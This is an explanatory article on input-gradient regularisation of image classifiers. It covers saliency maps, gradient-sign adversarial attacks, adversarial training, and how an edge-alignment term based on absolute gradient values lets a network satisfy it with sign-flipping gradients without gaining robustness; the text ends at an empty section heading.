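# Regularising saliency maps with absolute values: sign-flipping shortcuts and gradient masking

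## Input gradients, saliency maps and adversarial attacks

An image classifier, now almost always a neural network, is ordinarily trained only to assign each image to the correct class from a fixed list. Input-gradient regularisation adds a term to the training objective that depends on the classifier's input gradients, which measure how strongly its output responds to a small change in each pixel. Researchers add such terms mostly hoping to make classifiers resist adversarial perturbations, which are changes to an image, usually too faint for a person to notice, that make the classifier assign it to a wrong class.

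Some regularisation terms depend only on the absolute values of the gradient, so a network can satisfy them with gradients whose signs alternate from one pixel to the next, and remain easy to fool. This shortcut has a different cause from gradient masking, though the two are easy to confuse. In gradient masking, a model's gradients do not lead an attacker to adversarial examples that exist nearby.

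### Class gradient, loss gradient, saliency map

The network receives a colour image as a list of numbers between 0 and 1, three per pixel (red, green and blue). Images from ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, are usually 224 by 224 pixels, which makes 150,528 numbers per image. The network computes one score per class, called a logit, and predicts the class with the highest logit. The softmax function converts logits into probabilities. The classification loss, normally the cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct class, so it is near zero when that probability is near 1 and grows as the probability shrinks.

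The class gradient is the signed derivative of one class's logit with respect to each input number. Slightly brightening one channel of a pixel raises the logit if the corresponding entry is positive and lowers it if the entry is negative. The loss gradient is the derivative of the classification loss with respect to the same input numbers. For cross-entropy, it is a weighted sum of the class gradients, in which the correct class has weight p − 1, where p is its probability, and every other class is weighted by its own probability. When p is very close to 1, all the weights are close to zero, so the loss gradient nearly vanishes even if the class gradients are large.

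Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) introduced the saliency map in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* to rank the pixels of an image by their influence on a class score. In a linear model, the score is a weighted sum of the pixels, so the size of each weight gives the influence of its pixel. A deep network is highly nonlinear, but close to a given image a first-order Taylor expansion approximates it by a linear function whose weights are the class gradient. To get one value per pixel, Simonyan and colleagues took the largest absolute value of the gradient over the three colour channels.

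Much goes missing in that step. The table gives three possible class gradients at a single pixel.

| Class gradient | Red | Green | Blue | Saliency | Sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.2 | −0.5 | +0.1 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| B | +0.2 | +0.5 | +0.1 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| C | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

All three gradients give a saliency of 0.5. If someone brightens all three channels equally, the class score falls under gradient A (0.2 − 0.5 + 0.1 = −0.2 per unit of brightness) but rises under gradient B (+0.8). Taking the absolute value discards this difference. Taking the maximum discards which channel had the largest value and how large the other two were, so gradient C gets the same saliency as A even though its absolute values add up to almost twice as much.

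Llorente, Boal and Sánchez-Úbeda (2023), in *A matter of attitude*, tested whether the lost signs carry usable information. They blackened pixels in order of importance and tracked how often the network kept its original prediction. For a ResNet-18 (a common convolutional network) on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the area under the resulting curve was 0.23 with the ordinary saliency map and 0.11 with a map of the positive gradients alone, meaning that the predictions changed sooner with the second map. Some of this gap follows from the design, since black is the most harmful replacement for pixels where more brightness helps. But replacing pixels with white in the order given by the negative gradients produced nearly the same gap, 0.22 against 0.12, as one would expect if the signs correctly indicate the direction in which each pixel acts.

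### The most damaging small perturbation

An attacker who could repaint the whole image could change its class, so researchers limit how far the image may be altered. Usually, each colour value may move up or down by at most ε and must stay between 0 and 1. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which compares 186 robust models with ordinary ones, reports that the standard benchmark tracks with this limit set ε to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. In an image with 256 brightness levels, that is a change of up to eight levels for CIFAR-10 and four for ImageNet.

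Which perturbation within the limit does the most harm? Write x for the image, δ for the perturbation, L for the loss and g for the loss gradient at x. For a small δ, the first-order expansion gives

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

with one product for each colour value. The limit applies to every δᵢ separately, so the attacker can maximise each product alone. Where gᵢ is positive the best choice is δᵢ = +ε, and where gᵢ is negative it is δᵢ = −ε. Either way the product equals ε|gᵢ|. The best perturbation is therefore

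δ = ε · sign(g)

and it raises the loss by about

ε · (|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|).

The sum in brackets is the L1 norm of the loss gradient. The attacker needs the signs of g to build the perturbation, but the increase in loss does not depend on them.

The sum also explains why such a faint change can have a large effect. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that many tiny changes add up to a large one when they all push the output the same way. Random noise of the same strength mostly cancels out, because it raises the loss at some pixels and lowers it at others. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, measured an average gradient L1 norm of 3,013 for an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet, which is only about 0.02 for each of the 150,528 colour values. Goodfellow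 and colleagues expected the damage to grow in proportion to the number of inputs. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) corrected this to the square root of that number in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, because a layer's typical weights are smaller when it has more inputs.

All of this rests on a first-order approximation. For logistic regression, a linear classifier, the sign perturbation is the worst one possible. On a logistic regression model trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, Goodfellow and colleagues used it with ε = 0.25 to raise the error from 1.6% to 99%. For deep networks, the expansion is exact only for infinitely small steps. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues point out that higher-order terms could in principle dominate at realistic step sizes, but their experiments suggest that the first-order term usually does.

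Other measurements fit the linear approximation less well. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning that the input space divides into regions, each with a fixed gradient. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an image and its sign-perturbed version lie in different regions, and that a line in the attack direction meets significantly more non-linearity than one in a random direction. The gradient therefore changes between the image and its perturbed version. The formula may still work as an estimate, because crossing many boundaries need not bend the loss much.

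### Attacks, robust accuracy and adversarial training

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, computes the loss gradient once and adds ε times its sign to the image. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, FGSM with ε = 0.25 raised an undefended network's error rate to 89.4%.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the FGSM step. The attacker moves a short distance along the sign of the gradient, projects the result back to the nearest image within the limit, and recomputes the gradient there before moving again. Recomputing the gradient lets PGD cope with some of the curvature that FGSM misses. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured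 that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. They also found successful perturbations that point *against* the gradient at the original image, which shows that this gradient is only a local guide to the loss.

PGD can still fail. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced some failures to its fixed step size and others to the cross-entropy, whose gradient can vanish when the network is very confident. Their remedy, AutoAttack, combines four attacks that need no tuning by hand:

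- PGD with an automatic step size, on the cross-entropy;
- the same method on a loss that does not change when someone rescales the logits;
- FAB, another attack that uses gradients;
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients and only queries the model's outputs, up to 5,000 times per image.

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly after such an attack. The measured value is an upper bound on the model's true robust accuracy, since a stronger attack might find examples that this one missed. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported in all but two cases, and the difference exceeded ten percentage points for 13 models. They proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, and according to Bunzel it remains widely accepted in 2026.

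Adversarial training, in which the model trains on inputs perturbed to raise its loss, has held up best as a defence. Mądry and colleagues define it as finding the network weights that minimise the average loss when each image has the permitted perturbation that raises its loss the most. PGD approximates that perturbation, and ordinary training minimises the resulting loss. An earlier version by Goodfellow and colleagues, which gave equal weight to clean and FGSM-perturbed images, cut the 89.4% error on MNIST to 17.9%. Training on images with random noise of the same strength only cut it to 86.2%, so the benefit depends on the direction of the perturbation.

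Adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean images and is slower than ordinary training. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's comparison classifies 93.6% of clean images correctly and 75.28% under AutoAttack, while the best ordinary model classifies 99.5% of clean images correctly. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues counted eight passes through the network per batch of images for adversarial training with three PGD steps, compared with two for ordinary training.

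### Gradients inside the training loss

The alternative is to leave the images alone and put the gradient itself into the objective. The technique is older than adversarial examples. Drucker and Le Cun (1992), in *Improving generalization performance using double backpropagation*, wanted networks to do better on unseen data, and reasoned that small changes to an input should not change the output. They added a penalty on the derivatives to the usual training error. In the notation above, the classical objective is

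L(x) + λ · (g₁² + g₂² + … + gₙ²)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Training with this penalty takes two rounds of backpropagation, which computes derivatives by working backwards through the network. The first round runs from the loss back to the pixels and yields g. Because the penalty depends on the network's weights through g, the second round differentiates the penalty with respect to those weights, passing back through the calculation that produced g. An ordinary weight update can then reduce the loss and the penalty together. *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation* (Etmann, 2019) notes that automatic differentiation software has made this trivial to implement. The same method works for other functions of the gradient, and for class gradients as well as loss gradients. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues count five network passes per batch for a penalty on the L1 norm, which is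 more than ordinary training needs and fewer than adversarial training needs.

To first order, training on FGSM examples is equivalent to adding a gradient-norm penalty, as Simon-Gabriel and colleagues showed. Suppose a network trains on the average of its clean loss and its loss after an FGSM perturbation. By the first-order formula, the second loss is the clean loss plus ε times the L1 norm of g, so the average is the clean loss plus ε/2 times that norm.

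### The size of the gradient and its pattern

Researchers were drawn to these methods by interpretability as well as robustness. In *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017) noted that the raw input gradients of image classifiers are noisy and hard to read. Other researchers had responded by smoothing the gradients before displaying them. Ross and Doshi-Velez suspected that this hid a real defect, because attackers use the same noisy gradients. They hypothesised that training a network to have smoother gradients with fewer extreme values would make it both easier to interpret and harder to fool.

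They tested the squared penalty on a small convolutional network and three datasets of digit and letter images. The regularised networks held up well against adversarial examples made for other models. They did worse against examples made for the regularised networks, which the researchers conceded seemed vulnerable. The accuracy tests also used one-step attacks, which are weak by the standard that AutoAttack later set. This is thin evidence of robustness, but the idea that good-looking gradients and robust classification go together persisted.

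Later observations gave it some support. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues compared publicly available ImageNet models and found that adversarially trained models have much smaller loss gradients. For the ResNet-50, the average L1 norm was about 57 with adversarial training and 3,013 without it. The gradients of ordinary models resemble noise, while those of robust models resemble the image, with the large values mostly along its edges. Comparing trained models cannot show whether the size or the structure of the gradients *causes* the robustness.

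A regulariser can target the size of the gradient or its pattern over the image. Gradient-norm penalties limit the size. The L1 penalty, for example, halves when every entry of the gradient halves, and it doesn't depend on where in the image the entries are. Edge regularisation targets the pattern by rewarding cosine similarity between the gradient and a map of the image's edges, which stays the same when every entry of the gradient halves. *DeepDefense* (2025) instead aligns the loss gradient with the input image itself, so that perturbations at right angles to the image leave the loss unchanged to first order, though a perturbation with a component along the image can still raise it.

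In the first-order formula, the sum |g₁| + … + |gₙ| depends on the size of the gradient, not on how its values are arranged, so limiting the size directly limits the attack. Shaping the pattern can weaken a small attack only if it also makes the sum smaller.

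## The experiment that matched saliency maps to image edges

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues asked whether concentrating gradients along image edges helps make a model robust or is only a by-product of robustness. They first measured the pattern in ImageNet classifiers built as Swin transformers, networks that cut an image into patches and pass information between the patches. For each of 10,000 validation images, they computed the saliency map and the edge map, took the logarithm of both, and correlated the two across pixels.

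In an ordinarily trained Swin transformer, the average correlation was −0.45, so the class score was more sensitive to pixels in flat regions, such as a clear sky, than to pixels on edges. The average correlation was +0.56 in two robust models, one with adversarial training and one with a gradient-norm penalty. The standard deviation across images was about 0.15 in all three models, so the correlation probably had the same sign for almost every image. Using absolute values of the loss gradient instead of the saliency map gave nearly the same correlations (−0.44 for the ordinary model and +0.57 for the robust ones).

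A correlation of 0.56 accounts for less than a third of the variance. The researchers believe it understates the relationship, because the edge map also includes the outlines of background objects unrelated to the class. But both versions of the measurement use absolute values, so they contain no information about the signs.

### Turning the pattern into a training term

To test whether the pattern causes robustness, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained networks to have it. The edge map depends only on the image. They apply two Gaussian derivative filters, which blur the image slightly and measure how fast the brightness changes from left to right and from top to bottom. Then they square the two results and add them at each pixel:

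E = (horizontal derivative)² + (vertical derivative)²

They had used Sobel filters, another standard pair of derivative filters, for the correlations. Because E is built from squares, it is never negative, and a change from dark to light counts the same as a change from light to dark. Squaring also favours strong edges, since doubling the contrast quadruples E.

The training term compares a gradient v with E by means of a cosine similarity loss. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues name this loss without writing it out, but Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, had used one of the same name. In their definition it is

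1 − (v · E) / (‖v‖ ‖E‖)

where v · E is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖v‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of v. (They also keep the denominator above a tiny positive number, to avoid dividing by zero.) The loss is 0 if v is a positive multiple of E, 1 if the two are at right angles, and 2 if they point in opposite directions. The size of v plays no part.

If v is a class gradient, someone has to choose the class. ImageNet has 1,000 of them, and each needs its own pass back through the network. Ganz and colleagues added up the loss over all ten classes on CIFAR-10, but for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, they cut the cost by picking ten at random in each training iteration. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues draw a single class t for each image, with probabilities

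softmax(logits / 0.5)

The number 0.5 is called the temperature. Dividing by it doubles every logit, which has the same effect as squaring the network's class probabilities and rescaling them to add up to 1. If the network gives three classes probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the chances of drawing them are about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. The researchers chose this rule to favour likely classes. When the network is confident, the rule nearly always selects the predicted class, even if the prediction is wrong.

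The target is the same edge map, E, whichever class is chosen. Since E has no negative entries, a saliency map can match it perfectly only if brightening any edge pixel raises the score of every class the network considers likely. This is an odd requirement for a classifier, because its classes compete with one another.

### An aligned saliency map without robustness

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues first tried the loss gradient as v, then the saliency map, and finally the signed class gradient. They show all three on a ResNet-50 that uses GELU, a smooth activation function, instead of the usual piecewise linear one. The table gives the results, with accuracy under attack measured using ten steps of PGD at ε = 4/255.

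| Training | Cosine similarity to edge map | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | 75.05% | 1.04% |
| Edge term on loss gradient | 0.00 | 74.21% | 1.21% |
| Edge term on saliency map | 0.96 | 74.43% | 2.80% |
| Edge term on signed class gradient | 0.74 | 57.51% | 25.46% |
| Adversarial training | – | 59.38% | 38.22% |

With the loss gradient, the similarity was still 0.00 after more than 27 epochs (passes through the training images). A random direction would do as well, because its cosine similarity with an edge map of 150,528 colour values is typically about 0.003 in size. The researchers do not explain the failure. One possible obstacle is that brightening the edges can raise every class score at once but cannot raise the loss for every possible label, because the class probabilities must add up to 1 and so cannot all fall together. Training uses only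 the true label, so this could make alignment harder but not impossible. The researchers may also have stopped too early, or other settings might have worked.

The saliency map was easy to align with the edge map. Their cosine similarity reached 0.96, and the network's clean accuracy was only 0.6 percentage points lower than with ordinary training. The 0.96 somewhat overstates the alignment, because two maps without negative values have a positive cosine similarity even when they are unrelated. For the absolute values of two independent sets of Gaussian noise, it is about 0.64. The training term still clearly aligned the maps, but the model had almost no robustness to adversarial attacks.

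Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues attribute this to a shortcut in which the network matched the edge map with a gradient that "sign-flops at high frequency", meaning that its sign keeps reversing between nearby pixels. The saliency map uses the gradient's absolute value, so the training term did not penalise these reversals.

In the text, the researchers report only that the saliency version failed to produce a robust model. The 2.80% figure appears in the appendix illustration of the gradients. It is higher than the ordinary ResNet-50's 1.04%, but it is hardly evidence of partial robustness. An ordinary Swin transformer in the same paper kept 2.77% under ten-step PGD and 0.00% under AutoAttack.

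The drop in accuracy under PGD, from 74% to below 3%, also helps to distinguish this failure from gradient masking. The attack easily found adversarial examples by following the model's gradients. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues do not claim that gradient masking hindered attacks on this model, and their result gives no reason to think it did.

The evidence for the sign flipping itself is weaker. It consists of looking at pictures of gradients. The researchers did not count how often neighbouring pixels have opposite signs, or measure how much of the gradient's variation is at high frequencies. (Anyone checking the pictures should match them by description, because the row letters in the appendix text are one off from those in the caption.)

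Such a count would be most useful if done both before and after training, because the gradients of ordinary networks already look like noise and the team generally started from pre-trained networks. The edge term may have produced the alternating signs, or it may have changed the sizes of the gradient's entries and kept most of the original signs. In both cases the network satisfies the term without becoming robust, but only in the first would training have pushed it towards sign flipping.

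The comparison with the signed version is also confounded, because the saliency map drops two of the three colour channels at each pixel as well as the signs. A cleaner test would keep all three channels and only replace each entry of the class gradient with its absolute value. Another would add a penalty on sign changes between neighbouring pixels to the saliency version and check whether robustness appears. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues report neither test. The explanation is still plausible, because it fits the pictures, the near-perfect alignment and the tiny loss of clean accuracy.

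### Keeping the signs

Aligning the signed class gradient was harder than aligning the saliency map, and it changed the classifier far more. On the ResNet-50, the similarity reached 0.74 and clean accuracy fell by 17.5 points, but the network kept 25.46% accuracy under PGD attack, two thirds of what adversarial training achieved. The gradients were smooth and resembled the image.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues obtained their main result with a Swin transformer. Edge regularisation of the signed class gradient gave 76.80% clean accuracy and 35.02% under AutoAttack at ε = 4/255. An ordinary Swin transformer had 84.19% and 0.00%, and an adversarially trained one had 77.20% and 56.12%. Edge regularisation achieved a little over 60% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training, at about the same clean accuracy, without training on perturbed images. It took 128 epochs, compared with 100 for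 adversarial training. Because AutoAttack does not rely on gradients alone, there is less reason to suspect gradient masking here than in the PGD result for the ResNet-50. The paper's more thorough checks, such as transferring perturbations from another model, cover only the model with the gradient-norm penalty.

The researchers call this significant evidence that perceptual similarity directly causes robustness. They hope it will lead to architectures that focus on edges by design and are robust even after ordinary training. The result shows that training a network's saliency maps to match image edges can make the network more robust, but it does not establish that the edge pattern is the cause, because the training may also have changed other properties of the gradient, including its size.

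Their own measurements also count against a simple link between edges and robustness. The edge-regularised Swin transformer had an average correlation of +0.61 between log saliency and log edge strength, higher than the +0.56 of the adversarially trained model, yet its robust accuracy was 21 points lower. For the absolute loss gradient the order was reversed, with +0.39 for edge regularisation and +0.57 for adversarial training. And the saliency version on the ResNet-50 had large gradients in the right places and almost no robustness at all. (The team did not publish log correlations for that model, and the cosine depends mostly on the strongest edges, so the two measures could disagree.)

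All of this rests on little evidence. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues give one accuracy figure per model, with no spread over repeated training runs. Their appendix gives detailed training settings for adversarial training and the gradient-norm penalty but not for edge regularisation. Rodríguez Muñoz (2024) makes the same claim about edges in the abstract of an MIT master's thesis, *Adversarial robustness without perturbations*, but gives no figures there. The project page by Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues presents only the gradient-norm results. No other group seems to have published a replication of the edge experiment, in either its signed or its saliency version.

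The closest independent evidence comes from older work by Ganz and colleagues, who also aligned signed class gradients but gave each class its own target. In one version, the target points from the current image towards the average training image of the class. In another, it comes from a diffusion model, an image generator that can estimate which changes would make an image more typical of a class. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255 was 11.24% for the class averages and 23.97% for the diffusion targets. Ordinary training gave 0% and adversarial training 37.59%. On STL, which has only 5,000 training images, the diffusion targets did better than adversarial training, with 43.53% against 28.30% at ε = 4/255.

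These experiments make it more plausible that aligning signed gradients can help. None of them used absolute values, so they cannot confirm the shortcut. They also show that the results depend heavily on the target, even when the gradients keep their signs. When Ganz and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with a vision transformer, the diffusion targets still gave 22.1% at ε = 8/255, but the class averages gave 0.17%.

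## Why absolute values leave the signs free

Reversing the sign of a number does not change its absolute value. A training term that uses only |g|, the absolute values of a gradient g, therefore gives the same score to every gradient that differs from g only in its signs. If g has d non-zero entries, there are 2^d such gradients, counting g itself, because each entry can independently be positive or negative. For an ImageNet image with 150,528 colour values, that number has more than 45,000 digits. The same is true whether the term is a cosine similarity, a correlation or a norm, and whether it uses absolute values or squares.

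This count includes every gradient that the term permits, but a network may not be able to produce them all. It computes its gradients for every image from one set of weights, so the signs can't all be set independently. Still, the failed saliency experiment by Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues suggests that a network can produce at least some of the permitted patterns that leave it easy to fool.

Engineers meet the same ambiguity when an instrument records only the strength of a signal. *The discrete sign problem* (2016) studies how to recover a signal's signs from noisy measurements of its magnitude. Magnitudes alone do not determine the signs, so its method also relies on the fact that, in its setting, the signs can change only a limited number of times along the signal. A row of 224 pixels has about 2.7 × 10^67 possible sign patterns, but only 49,954 of them have two changes or fewer. Signs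 picked at random would change about 112 times along the row. A sign-blind regulariser sets no such limit, so nearly all the patterns it allows change sign many times.

There are good reasons to drop the signs when displaying a gradient. According to Llorente and colleagues, researchers commonly keep the signs for handwritten digits but not for ImageNet photographs, where signed maps seemed to look worse. Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025), in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*, give a theoretical argument for squaring. Many explanation methods average the gradient over perturbed copies of an image, and squaring prevents positive and negative gradients from cancelling in the average. They also prove that in integrated gradients, a popular method, the sign at a pixel can depend on the chosen strength of the perturbation, so a negative sign need not mean that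 the pixel counts against the class. These arguments concern what to show a person, whereas dropping the sign in a training term leaves it unconstrained.

Taking the maximum over the colour channels leaves some of the gradients' magnitudes free as well as their signs. If the saliency at a pixel is m, one channel must have a gradient of +m or −m, and the other two can take any value from −m to m. The permitted gradients form the surface of a cube with sides of length 2m, on which the sum of the three absolute values ranges from m to 3m. Two networks with identical saliency maps can therefore differ by up to a factor of three in how far a small perturbation can move the class score.

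Cosine similarity also does not constrain the gradient's overall scale, so a gradient 1,000 times larger gets the same score, even when the signs are kept.

### An example with four pixels

An example is a grey image with four pixels in a row and the edge map E = (1, 3, 3, 1). We compare two loss gradients, where k is any positive number.

| | k(1, 3, 3, 1) | k(1, −3, 3, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity to E, absolute values | 1 | 1 |
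| Cosine similarity to E, signs kept | 1 | 0 |
| Sum of absolute values | 8k | 8k |
| Most damaging perturbation | (+ε, +ε, +ε, +ε) | (+ε, −ε, +ε, −ε) |
| First-order rise in the loss | 8kε | 8kε |

The absolute values of both gradients equal kE, so both match the edge map perfectly. If we keep the signs, multiplying each entry of the second gradient by the matching entry of E gives k, −9k, 9k and −k. These products add up to zero, so the gradient is at right angles to the edge map, and a signed regulariser would score their similarity as zero.

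The last row is the same for both gradients, so alternating signs alone do not make a network more vulnerable. To first order, the damage depends on k, and neither version of the cosine restricts k.

The two gradients do respond differently to ordinary changes in an image. If all four pixels brighten by b, the loss changes by 8kb with the first gradient and by nothing with the second, because 1 − 3 + 3 − 1 = 0. A ramp that adds 0, b, 2b and 3b to the pixels changes the loss by 12kb with the first gradient and again by nothing with the second (−3 + 6 − 3 = 0). Even a curved profile of 0, b, 4b and 9b has no effect with the second gradient. Smooth shading like this doesn't change its loss, but a faint jagged pattern whose signs match the gradient's has the full effect of 8kε.

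Gradients that alternate in sign between neighbouring pixels may explain why the saliency version of edge regularisation reduced clean accuracy so little. Neighbouring pixels in photographs usually have similar brightness, so a classifier can probably have large gradients of this kind without its output changing much from one natural image to the next. If the gradients were large and all had the same sign, the output would vary with the lighting, and ordinary training would tend to correct that. However, this argument rests on a linear example with four pixels, and nobody seems to have measured the effect in a trained network.

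### Moving the energy to high frequencies

The discrete Fourier transform makes the difference between the two gradients precise. It writes a row of values as a sum of waves of different frequencies. The lowest frequency is a constant, and the highest is a wave that changes sign from each pixel to the next. The energy at each frequency is the squared size of its wave.

For k(1, 3, 3, 1), the constant component has 80% of the energy, the alternating wave has none, and a wave that completes one cycle over the four pixels has the remaining 20%. For k(1, −3, 3, −1), the alternating wave has 80%, the constant component has none, and the one-cycle wave still has 20%.

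The same exchange happens in rows of any even length. Multiplying the values by +1, −1, +1, −1 and so on shifts every frequency by half the sampling rate, so slow waves become fast ones. In two dimensions, a checkerboard of signs does this both horizontally and vertically. In an image 224 pixels wide, energy near zero cycles per image moves close to 112 cycles, the highest frequency available, while the total energy stays the same.

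The signs don't have to alternate this regularly. If each sign is independently random, the energy spreads evenly over all frequencies on average, as in white noise. The sign changes that Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues described could form a regular checkerboard or an irregular pattern. In both cases, the smoothness of the absolute map doesn't change, because the frequencies of |g| depend only on the magnitudes.

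(Mehrpanah and colleagues also describe the gradient in terms of frequencies, and conclude that taking a gradient amplifies high ones. Their frequencies describe how the output varies as the value of a single pixel changes, and so concern gradient variation across inputs, not patterns across one image.)

### Why training may leave the signs as they are

A training term can permit bad sign patterns without producing them. The result depends on how training changes the gradient, and the edge term on absolute values does not favour either sign.

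The derivative of |g| with respect to g is +1 where g is positive and −1 where it is negative. If a larger magnitude at some pixel would improve the match, the edge term pushes a positive entry up and a negative entry down, so both move away from zero. Write a for the vector of absolute values and C for its cosine similarity to E. The derivative of C with respect to one magnitude aᵢ is

(1 / ‖a‖) · (Eᵢ / ‖E‖ − C · aᵢ / ‖a‖)

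This is positive wherever the pixel's share of the gradient is too small for the strength of its edge. It is always positive at aᵢ = 0 if the pixel has an edge, so a small step away from zero in either direction improves the match.

The table shows this for k(1, −3, 3, −1) with k = 1, as the second entry gradually changes from −3 to the correct value of +3.

| Second entry | Similarity, absolute values | Similarity, signs kept |
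|---|---|---|
| −3 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| −1 | 0.90 | 0.39 |
| 0 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| +1 | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| +3 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

If the comparison keeps the signs, correcting a wrong sign raises the similarity throughout the change, so training has a slope to follow. If it uses absolute values, the similarity first falls, then returns to its starting level.

The dip is deep here because the second pixel accounts for 45% of the squared edge map. A single pixel in a real image usually has a much smaller share. If its share is one thousandth, setting its gradient to zero lowers a perfect similarity only to 0.9995, and the ordinary randomness of training could easily push the gradient past zero to the opposite sign. The dip becomes a serious obstacle only if the signs over a large area of strong edges have to reverse together.

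Taking the maximum over channels removes even this obstacle. Suppose the red entry at a pixel is m and should become −m. If the green entry first grows to m, it keeps the saliency at m while the red entry passes through zero to −m. The gradient then moves along a side of the cube of permitted gradients, from one face to the opposite one. The edge term neither penalises nor rewards this movement. It also acts directly on only one channel per pixel, since the derivative of a maximum is zero for every channel except the largest.

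The missing reward probably matters more than the dip. Signs can change during training, because the classification loss still influences them and every weight update changes many gradient entries at once. But the edge term has the same value whichever signs result. If the network starts with signs that vary from pixel to pixel, it can satisfy the term by adjusting the magnitudes and keeping most of the signs.

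### Where high-frequency gradients come from

In ordinary networks, the gradient's signs do seem to vary irregularly between neighbouring pixels before any edge training. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues displayed the perturbations that ten-step PGD finds for ordinarily trained models, and noted that these look even more like noise than the gradients do, except on images with very flat backgrounds. Each PGD step adds only the signs of the gradient, so noise-like perturbations suggest irregular signs, although this is only a judgement from pictures.

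Part of the irregularity comes from the architecture. Convolutional networks shrink the image in stages, often by applying a filter at every second position (a stride of two). Backpropagation then maps the gradient from the smaller grid back to the larger one. Shu (2026), in *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers*, describes this as inserting zeros between the values and then applying the filter in reverse, which can produce periodic artefacts if the filter fills the gaps unevenly. Odena, Dumoulin and Olah (2016), in *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts*, show that with a filter three pixels wide and a stride of two, some positions receive twice as many contributions as others in one dimension, and four times as many in two dimensions.

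Max-pooling, another way of shrinking the image, keeps only the largest value in each small window. In the backward pass, the position that held this value receives the whole gradient and the others receive none. Average-pooling divides the gradient equally across the window, which makes it smoother. Odena and colleagues suspected that max-pooling caused the less organised high-frequency patterns they saw alongside the checkerboards.

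Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2024) measured these effects in *Saliency Strikes Back*. They took the Fourier transform of the gradient, averaged its amplitude over all directions at each frequency, and fitted a straight line to the result. The closer the line's downward slope is to zero, the more high-frequency content the gradient has. They followed the gradient backwards through a ResNet-50, layer by layer, and found a jump in the slope at each max-pooling step between blocks. An untrained ResNet-50 showed a similar profile, which suggests that the profile comes from the architecture rather than training. Replacing max-pooling with average-pooling reduced the high frequencies.

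Their appendix describes that replacement as covering strided convolutions too, so the ResNet comparison does not cleanly isolate the effect of max-pooling. The results for VGG16 are easier to interpret because this older network shrinks the image only by max-pooling. Its slope also rose at each pooling step, while the trained convolutions in between tended to smooth the gradient. Pooling with a stride of one, which barely shrinks the image, added less high-frequency content than a stride of two, but going from two to four made no significant difference. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) takes the pooling explanation from Muzellec and colleagues and does not test it again.

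However, a gradient can contain high frequencies without alternating signs. The row (2, 0, 2, 0) has half of its energy in the fastest wave and no negative entry. *Feature Visualization* (2017) describes the checkerboards from striding and pooling as patterns in the *magnitude* of the gradient. The edge term acts on magnitudes, so it would work against such a pattern wherever the edge map is smooth, and only the high-frequency content in the signs would survive.

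A result from Muzellec and colleagues suggests that the signs do matter. Their filter, FORGrad, removes high frequencies from a gradient to improve explanations. On a ResNet-50, it raised the faithfulness score of the ordinary saliency map from 0.18 to 0.28. This score measures how well the map ranks the pixels that the prediction depends on. Filtering the gradient before computing the explanation helped more than filtering the finished map. The four-pixel example shows why the order could matter. Averaging each pair of neighbours in (1, −3, 3, −1) gives −1, 0 and 1, because opposite signs largely cancel, whereas taking absolute values first gives 2, 3 and 2.

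Muzellec and colleagues regard the high frequencies as uninformative noise. They used the gradient to predict how the network's output changes under a perturbation, and the filtered gradient was almost as accurate as the full one. Replacing the gradient with zeros, random noise or a shuffled copy made the predictions worse. But they varied the size of the perturbation and do not describe matching its signs to the gradient, as an attacker would. For k(1, −3, 3, −1), testing with smooth perturbations would show no effect from the high frequencies, although they account for most of the damage an attacker can do.

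The link from these architectural effects to the saliency shortcut is an inference, because none of this work trained a network with an edge term. Odena and colleagues suggested that uneven gradients might make adversarial examples worse, but said they had not investigated this. Muzellec and colleagues only proposed that filtering gradients during training might improve robustness. The inference is more plausible for the ResNet-50 on which Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues showed the shortcut than for their Swin transformers. Muzellec and colleagues found that filtering helped less in a vision transformer, which does not use max-pooling, and they think a different mechanism may be at work there.

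### What readers and attackers get from the gradient

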